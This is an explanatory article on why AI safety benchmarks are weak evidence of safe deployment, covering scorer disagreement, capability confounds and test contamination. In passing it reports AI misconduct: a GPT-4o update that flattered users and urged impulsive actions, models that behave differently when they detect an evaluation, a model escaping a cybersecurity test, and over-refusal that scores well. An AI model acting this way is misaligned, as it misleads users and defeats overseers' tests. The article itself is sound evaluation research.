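# Limits of public safety benchmarks and the search for rare failures in AI systems

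## How a benchmark score becomes a claim of safety

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to show how often an AI model does something harmful, such as helping with a fraud or repeating a slur. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, auditors collect them, and regulators have begun to write them into rules. In each setting, people read a good score as evidence that a system is safe to deploy. Researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is, especially when the failures that matter are so rare that a test of a few thousand items would probably miss them.

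In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, although it had done well in OpenAI's tests. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

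OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the tests. OpenAI's checks before a release included offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts, with no users involved), safety evaluations that looked mostly for harm by malicious users, and hands-on sessions with in-house experts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few experts' unease. It decided to release the model, and later described this as "the wrong call".

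The update added a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests also counted these ratings. Training had therefore pushed the model towards what the tests measured, so one would expect good test results whether or not the answers helped people.

Sycophancy in this model was common enough to appear within two days of ordinary use. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, lists such evaluations in the published material on GPT-5. These evaluations test for a failure the company already knows about. Failures that would not appear in the test or in a weekend of monitoring are harder to address.

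### One item, from prompt to percentage

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five public benchmarks and tests 24 language models on them. The smallest benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts that almost anyone would call harmful. Suppose one is a request for a telephone script to trick an old man out of his savings. The evaluator's program sends the prompt to the model, usually in a fresh conversation and under fixed settings, and stores the response.

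The response then goes to the scorer, which typically consists of a judge model (a second language model that reads the response), a rubric with the criteria for harm, and a threshold. The judge might rate this response 2 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. If the evaluator counts ratings of 3 and above as "unsafe", the program records "safe". It repeats this for the other 99 prompts and calculates the percentage of safe responses. If two are unsafe, the score is 98%.

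An overall safety score leaves out much of the detail in the results. A flat refusal and a vague, half-helpful answer may both count as "safe". The score also doesn't show how failures are distributed. If a benchmark has 1,000 items in 20 categories of 50, ten failures give a score of 99% whether they are spread across the categories or all fall under self-harm, where the score would then be 80%. A model that refuses everything also gets full marks on harmful prompts, which is why XSTest, another of the five benchmarks, mixes safe prompts with unsafe ones.

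Published figures resemble the invented one. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that violate its usage policy. The rate was 99.06% when the model reasoned at length before answering and 98.45% when it did not. Roughly one response in 80 was therefore not harmless, and the prompts were all in English. The margin of error can account for noise in the sample, but not for how the model responds in other languages or to prompts that nobody thought to write.

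### What the scores are good for, and who cites them

A benchmark is well suited to comparing models because every model gets the same items and the same scorer. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are also cheap enough for developers to run repeatedly during training. This makes them useful for regression checks, which look for things a new version does worse than the old one. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, a change that would be hard to notice in casual use. The model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where it runs with extra safety instructions, so a score from one set-up may not carry over to another.

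Official guidance makes only limited claims for automated tests. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, introduced a draft with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends such tests especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and says they cannot meet every objective. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says the tests offer scale and consistency and recommends them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. The guide deals mainly with tests of capability and leaves out both the interpretation of results and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A safety benchmark measures propensity, and inferring safety from its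 score is interpretation, so the guide does not cover that step.

People still treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety, most visibly in system cards. In its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic cites high harmless response rates and a low rate of refusing benign requests. Reporting on public benchmarks has been patchy, though. Kaiyom and colleagues checked whether their 24 models already had published results on the five benchmarks, and found none for 13 of them, including GPT-4o.

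Benchmark scores are playing a growing role in law. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expect benchmarks to help decide whether high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm. They also expect benchmarks to play a part in the regular audits that EU and British law require of the largest online platforms. The centre has since proposed safety benchmarks as one of two triggers for identifying systemic risk. Good scores can also help a developer avoid an independent external evaluation, which is a more searching test. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models allows this if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI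 Code of Practice*, that judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark results.

In China, a generative AI model's output counts as compliant if the service meets set test scores and some requirements on paperwork and technical measures. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk, including incitement to subversion and breaches of privacy. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer.

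The people who build safety benchmarks seem to put less weight on them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark developers. Those in industry described safety evaluations that relied on user logs, user feedback and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) rather than published benchmarks. One developer thought a good score mainly let a company say "oh, my product is okay". Five people, most of whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media, cannot represent a whole industry. But if the pattern is general, outsiders judge a system by numbers that insiders do not rely on in their own decisions.

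### From a good score to safe deployment

Safety assurance is a justified claim, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a stated use is acceptably low. Its most developed form is the safety case, a written argument that ties each claim to its evidence. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but the inference "this model scored well, so it is safe to deploy" needs five premises that people rarely write down:

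1. The score measures harm. Responses that the scorer marks "safe" would not hurt anyone, and those it marks "unsafe" might.
2. Nobody prepared the model for these items, in training or otherwise, so that it would do as well on new ones.
3. The items cover the ways in which the model can fail in the use at issue.
4. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
5. There were enough trials to reveal a failure rate high enough to matter.

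None of OpenAI's tests covered sycophancy, and the A/B test measured approval when it should have measured benefit. Gaps in coverage are common. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks as part of the evidence that such tests concentrate on known risks.

Ordinary good practice can prepare a model for the test. The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of risk questions to improve the model during training, then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the final assessment draws on the same questions, a pass is weak evidence of how the model will handle new ones. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and act differently in each.

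The number of trials matters because so many people use these systems. If a harmful answer turns up once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. But if 500 million people each ask one question a week, that answer will turn up about 5,000 times a week.

Even if all five premises hold, someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because no test can settle that. The Chinese pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be reasonable for questions chosen to provoke bad answers but would be alarming in everyday use.

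Some critics reject the inference from benchmark scores to safety altogether. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares the intended role of benchmarks in regulation to that of crash tests for cars, and argues that safety scores do not indicate how a model performs after deployment. That seems too strong, if only because bad scores are informative. A model that helps with a third of plainly harmful requests is not ready for the public, and that conclusion requires far fewer than five premises. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a critique of benchmarks as evidence of compliance with the EU Act, argues more moderately that fixed tests complement expert red teaming but cannot replace it. Inferring safety from a good score does depend on the five premises, which may hold for one product and fail for another.

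### Edge cases and the ways a failure can be rare

An edge case is an unusual input or combination of circumstances that causes a normally working system to fail. People often use the term more loosely. Kaiyom and colleagues chose XSTest partly for its "edge cases", but many of its prompts are ordinary questions with borderline wording, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

An edge case can arise by accident, while an adversarial input is chosen or built to make the system fail. This difference matters when estimating risk, because an attacker who finds an input that works will use it again, and its frequency in ordinary traffic is then a poor guide to the risk. An edge case also isn't necessarily unlike the training data. A model may handle something new well, and it may fail on an odd combination of things it saw thousands of times in training. A single input can still be an edge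 case, adversarial, and unlike the training data.

A little notation helps to show why failures are rare. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution and scored by a stated rule, ends in a failure. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same query can get a good answer now and a bad one later. Call the probability that a given query *x* produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *e*(*x*), and let *p*(*x*) be the share of all queries that *x* makes up. Then

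failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) · *e*(*x*),

where the sum runs over every possible query. A term in this sum can be tiny because either factor is tiny.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets the dose wrong whenever a parent gives a child's weight in stones, which happens in one query in 200,000. Here *p* is very small and *e* is 1. A tester will see the failure the first time she types such a query, but she will never see it by repeating 10,000 other queries, however many times she runs them.

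Now suppose that the chatbot handles stones correctly but misstates the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, which customers constantly ask about, once in 50,000 times. The benchmark may well include this question. If the tester samples only one answer, the chatbot has a 99.998% chance of passing, yet if a million customers ask the question in a month, about 20 of them will get the wrong figure. To find this error, the tester mainly needs more answers to the same question, not more questions.

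In long tasks, a failure can be rare because it needs several conditions at once, which is harder to see in the formula. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through many actions on a computer, is asked to free disk space on a company server. It picks a folder that nobody has opened for a year, follows a shortcut in it to an archive on another machine, and deletes the old files there, which were the only backup. Each step is ordinary and would probably pass a test of its own. The harm requires a shortcut that leads off the server, permission to delete files on the other machine, and files with no second copy. If each condition holds in one task in 100, independently of the others, all three hold in one task in a million. But a neglected server with stray shortcuts is also more likely to have lax permissions and missing backups, so the real figure could be many times higher.

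## Whether a safety score measures harm

Inferring from a good score that a model is safe to deploy assumes that the score measures harm. A program cannot check a response for harm the way it can check a sum, so a benchmark records something easier to observe, such as whether the model refused or whether its answer contained usable instructions. Psychologists have the same difficulty measuring anxiety and intelligence. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after.

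Many benchmark developers offer no evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed almost half of those definitions as contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

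People also find harm hard to define. One of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed, who had built a mental-health benchmark, found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their own field. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get acceptable agreement. Another developer thought such disagreement was natural because she saw safety as subjective. If she is right, a safety score partly reflects whose judgement the rubric follows.

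### Comparing tests with each other

Researchers have no direct measure of harm to check benchmarks against, so they compare benchmarks with each other. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same harm, and discriminant validity if its scores are not strongly correlated with those from tests of different harms. It needs both, because two tests that agree may both be measuring something other than that harm.

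Suppose two benchmarks each have questions about fraud and about privacy, and an evaluator uses them to rank four models, A to D, from safest to least safe. On fraud, the first benchmark gives the order A, B, C, D and the second gives A, B, D, C. Spearman's correlation, a common measure of agreement between rankings, runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The two fraud rankings have a correlation of 0.8, so they largely agree. The first benchmark's privacy questions give the order B, D, A, C, which has a correlation of 0 with its fraud order. Because the fraud and privacy rankings are unrelated, it makes sense to report them separately.

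Suppose instead that the first benchmark's privacy order had been A, B, D, C, close to its fraud order but unrelated to the second benchmark's privacy order. The first benchmark's privacy score would then seem to depend less on privacy than on something all its questions share, perhaps a judge model that gives long answers lower scores.

### Five benchmarks with their scorers swapped

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five popular benchmarks that should agree, since all five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer, which gave 25 test conditions. They ran 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered so that they no longer refuse), and six that other developers had trained further, some on financial or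 medical text. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same answer, so any difference between their ratings came from the scoring.

The differences were large. The table shows how the scorers rated one set of answers, those to the prompts of the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | What it looks for in a response | Share marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | some level of answer | 97% |
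| StrongREJECT | no refusal, with specific and convincing content | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | compliance that violates policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave unsafe rates close to 100% on the other prompt sets, so its scores barely distinguish models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared rankings. The other four scorers still gave rates from 12% to 45%. Part of that range comes from different definitions rather than mistakes. For example, a general explanation of how data breaches expose people may raise an ethical concern but contain no specific harmful detail. A company worried about its reputation and a regulator worried about working instructions could reasonably choose different scorers. But a pass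 mark, such as the 90% in the Chinese standard, has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the scorer.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether a benchmark's scorer or its prompts affected the unsafe rate more by changing one while holding the other fixed. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped scorers and 9.9 when they swapped prompts. They call this suggestive, since the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05). They also can't tell which part of the scorer is responsible, because the judge model, rubric and threshold all changed together. JailbreakBench's scorer, which has a strict criterion, gave the steadiest results across prompt sets. HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected for toxic wording with an automatic filter, produced the most disagreement among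 scorers. Prompts with toxic wording can easily get answers that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

Changing the benchmark also changed the models' safety ranking, mostly in the middle. Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model, ranked among the three safest in every condition, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model trained for financial use, spanned nine rank positions, while a medical model and another finance model each spanned six. Someone choosing between two such models might find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

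Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ran the comparison from the toy example on ten kinds of harm. A category passed if different benchmarks' rankings for that harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's rankings for different harms. Fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm passed narrowly. Fraud had the largest margin, with a correlation of 0.842 for the same harm against 0.813 for different harms, and the other three passed by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice failed by less than 0.03.

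With 13 models, gaps of this size could easily be chance, so the count of four categories in ten deserves little weight. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small set of models can be. The correlation between two safety tests for agents was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18.

The gap is much wider for the remaining three categories. There was little agreement between benchmarks on hate and harassment (0.387), political campaigning (0.372) or privacy (0.290), although each benchmark's rankings for these harms resembled its own rankings for other harms (about 0.7). Scorers disagreed most on borderline prompts. One asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, and some scorers penalise any substantial explanation while others penalise only step-by-step detail. Some also marked a response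 as unsafe when the model refused but then explained the subject.

High correlations between scores for different harms are not necessarily a defect. If training has taught a model a general habit of refusing or complying, a model that helps with fraud probably helps with malware too. Abliterated models, which have been modified to stop them refusing, also tend to do badly on every kind of harm. But a reader then learns little more from separate fraud and malware scores than from a single score.

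### When the scorer is wrong

Scorers also make mistakes that human readers can identify. A scorer may flag a harmless response (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a miss). Let π be the true share of harmful responses, *m* the share of these that the scorer misses, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags. Then

reported unsafe rate = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*.

When harm is rare, an automated grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases it catches. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares such a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, each about one response and one category of harm. People found harm in 146 of them, or 2.9%. The grader missed 76 of those, more than half, but also raised 233 false alarms, so its overall rate was 6.1%, about twice the rate people found. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful content had an educational or explanatory framing.

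If a second model did twice as much harm and the grader kept the same error rates, the reported rate would rise only from 6.1% to 7.3%. A developer might well dismiss that increase as noise.

Some scorers miss harm more often than they flag it wrongly, and others do the reverse. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge model disagreed with people on 46 of 500 responses, and 43 of these were false alarms. The scorer in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had 74 misses and 10 false alarms. Reviewers rechecked these 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the scorer on 18, so the first human labels contained errors too. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, any mistakes shared by the scorer and the first labeller would have gone undetected. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar miss more violations than they wrongly flag when judging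 the same task, while ChatGPT wrongly flags more than it misses.

An evaluator can use a sample of human labels to estimate how often a judge misses harmful answers (*m*) and how often it flags harmless ones (*f*), then correct for both errors. If *r* is the reported rate of harmful answers, the true rate is (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). This works only while the error rates stay the same, and a new model that answers in a different style may change them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes systematic failures in judges applied to unfamiliar kinds of data. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

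The format of the question can affect a safety score as much as the judge. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and open questions, and their safety scores changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a sycophancy test, the models scored 19.6 points higher with open questions. He scored multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and open answers with a judge model, so the gap reflects the combined effect of question format and scoring method, and doesn't show that the models became safer.

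### Safety scores that follow capability

Even a scorer that always matched human judgement would not help if the questions tested the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

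They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and put the scores on a common scale. They then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

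Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms. Both are higher than the average correlation between the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.675. Scores on tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, were negatively correlated with capability, at between −0.28 and −0.43. The correlation for a sycophancy test was −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

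A test whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be relevant to safety, because false answers can hurt people and a more capable model may give fewer of them. But a score that would have risen anyway cannot show that a developer's safety work succeeded. A low correlation does not by itself show that a test measures safety, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

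These models are now old, but two studies from September 2026 support the same conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure, dropped eight with saturated scores or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Capability benchmarks agreed well with each other, even when one was meant to measure knowledge and the other reasoning. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

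The way a benchmark was scored predicted its results better than the concept it tested did. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both or neither used a judge model (a coefficient of 0.526), but testing the same concept did not make their rankings more similar (−0.058). When they divided the scoring formats more finely, sharing a concept did make rankings more similar, but only half as much as sharing a format.

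They also examined BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

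*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion about BBQ with a different method. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. In the version Ai2 used, success on a question can depend on several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without indicating which benchmarks were about safety. The two main dimensions that emerged matched general reasoning and safety. BBQ had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost no correlation with safety. Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with safety, ignoring the sign, which depends only on the direction of the scale.

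Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different mix of benchmarks might yield other dimensions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that statisticians designed these methods for human test results, which often differ from AI benchmark data. Still, *BenchMIRT* and *Safetywashing* both find, using different methods, that tests of harmful requests measure something other than capability.

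### Refusal and the overall score

Much of what those tests measure seems to be how readily a model refuses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks with up to 192 models and found three separate abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, agreed closely (0.89). Both correlated strongly and negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

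Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal. This supports discriminant validity, but it is a problem for anyone who averages safety scores, because a model that refuses everything scores well overall if most of the benchmarks in the average reward refusal.

Blanket suspicion can also pay on tests where the model acts as the judge. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to say which records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

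F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Even a single refusal benchmark may combine several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied 81 models' answers to HarmBench, using scores from *HELM Safety*. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, first from one general ability per model and then from three separate abilities, covering direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Using three abilities reduced the prediction error (log-loss) from 0.322 to 0.258. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics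 on request depends largely on what it has memorised, which has little to do with its readiness to help a criminal. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but by much less.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls comparisons between safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm, and Desai and colleagues likewise warn against reading weak agreement between them as evidence of poor construction. This is a fair defence of individual benchmarks, but it makes an overall safety score harder to justify. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that such a score may also give a rare harm the same weight as a common one. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would distinguish six leading models. On a scale from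 0 to 1, he got 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The score's reliability could therefore be anywhere from nil to high, and he concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on it.

### Screening out bad models

A developer could defend safety benchmarks as good enough to catch bad models, even if they are too crude to rank good ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results give this some support, since the models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places whichever prompts and scorer were used. For six of the seven more concrete categories, including fraud and malware, different benchmarks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.85. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree even more closely. Among agent tests, AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, it had a correlation of 0.72 with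 a separate jailbreak test, although with 19 models the uncertainty was large (0.17 to 0.97).

A developer has good reason to hold back a model that ranks among the least safe on fraud and malware under several scorers. The case for screening is weaker when the decision is difficult. Two of the models that stayed at the unsafe end were abliterated, meaning that someone had deliberately removed their refusals, which a simple test can detect. A model with an accidental weakness is more likely to rank in the middle, where positions shifted by as many as nine places. For privacy or political campaigning, a model that fails one screen may pass another.

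A model can also pass a safety screen because it is incompetent. Of 18 models tested on AgentHarm, the one with the safest score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on a test of scientific knowledge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. If a developer later makes the failing agent more capable without changing its willingness to help, the apparent safety may disappear.

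Screening also requires a test that some models fail. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four sets of harmful prompts in *HELM Safety* now have average pass rates of 92% to 94%, and almost every model passes almost every item. Those three sets could still catch an unusually bad model, but they are of little use for comparing the models that pass.

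## Whether the model has been prepared for the test

When almost every model passes almost every item, the models may have become safer, or their training may have covered the items. Inferring safety from the score assumes that training did not cover them. Contamination means that a model has been exposed to test items or their answers, in training or during the test, so that its score overstates how well it does on new items. People use the word for four different things, and a method that detects or prevents one can miss the others.

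### Four kinds of preparation

The simplest kind of contamination occurs when the training data contains a verbatim copy of a test question, such as a request for a telephone script to trick an old man out of his savings. Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. Users also paste test questions into chatbots, and a developer may later train on those conversations.

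The training data may instead contain the request in other words, or in Spanish. It may also contain discussions of the item or synthetic text based on it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that these can remain after a developer has removed every exact copy. Training on reworded items can still raise a model's score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items.

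A developer can also write thousands of new scam requests in the benchmark's style and train the model to refuse them. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the model never sees a test item, but its score may be a poor guide to how it handles frauds described differently. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls such training "benchmaxxing".

Finally, a model can find the answers while the test is running. This mostly applies to agents, which can search files and the web. In August 2026 Tom Chivers of Semafor reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

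Copies of a test can get into the training data without anyone intending it, because developers collect so much text. Developers usually train on a test's style deliberately, though they may be aiming for a better model rather than a better score. It can also happen by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning) warns that developers can accidentally train on properties they meant to hold back for evaluation. A model can also find and use answers during a test without anyone intending it, because the evaluator left them accessible.

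### Looking for signs of exposure

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test items. A program cuts each item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and flags any training document that contains one of them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that researchers used such a search to find prompts from safety evaluations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that developers use for training. The search can wrongly flag a document that shares only a stock phrase with a test item, such as "give me a step-by-step guide on how to", and it misses reworded or translated items. Outsiders can seldom run it because most developers don't release their training data.

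Benchmark authors can make the search easier by putting a marker, a unique string of random characters, in every file they publish. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string before training. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the model can complete the string, which it could hardly do without having trained on a document that contains it. This check can raise a false alarm, because that document may have been a web page that quoted the marker but none of the test items. The method also misses any item that someone copied into a forum post without its marker.

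Other methods check whether a model finds an item unusually familiar. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Text from outside the training data tends to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a method called Min-K% Prob, which *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) uses to check whether a chatbot had already seen the data chosen for its further training, looks only at these. For the *n* least probable words *w* in an item,

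familiarity = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*).

Suppose an item has 20 words and the evaluator uses the two least probable. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the familiarity is about −2.0. If they are 0.001 and 0.0001, it is about −8.1, and the model has probably not seen the item.

Generic text gets a high familiarity score whether or not the model has seen it. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a test that reduces this problem by comparing the model's confidence on each original item with its confidence on a similar new one. The threshold between "seen" and "unseen" also varies by model family, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Failing to detect text the model has seen may be the bigger problem. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that familiarity signals become much weaker at the scale of modern pretraining, and the survey *Beyond the Black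 Box* (2026) reports that later training on human feedback can erase them.

Recitation of test items is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, on 20 benchmarks. Each model could keep writing after it answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test items word for word. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions and at least one typo. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

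False alarms are rare with such a strict criterion, though they may occur in one benchmark whose sentences come in near-identical pairs. But a model can benefit from an item it never recites. When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided, so the 16.6 points are an upper limit on what it gained from the items it recited.

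An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on items from before and after the date when its training data ends. A sharp drop at that date suggests the model had seen the older items, but it may also mean the newer ones are harder, which can easily happen with competition problems. If the new items follow an old template, a model trained on the template will do well on both sets, and the comparison will not reveal the preparation.

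A twin test controls for difficulty by matching new items to the old ones as closely as possible. If the match is poor, the test gives a false alarm. It also tends to miss training on the original test's style, because a good twin has the same style.

### What happened on capability tests

The best evidence about contamination comes from tests of capability rather than safety. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test built to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, matching the number of steps in the originals. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched, which left 1,205 problems.

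Several checks suggested that the GSM1k problems closely matched those in GSM8k. People who were shown five problems, one of them from GSM1k, and rewarded for spotting it picked the right one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets. If a newer model scored much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, harder questions were therefore unlikely to be the reason.

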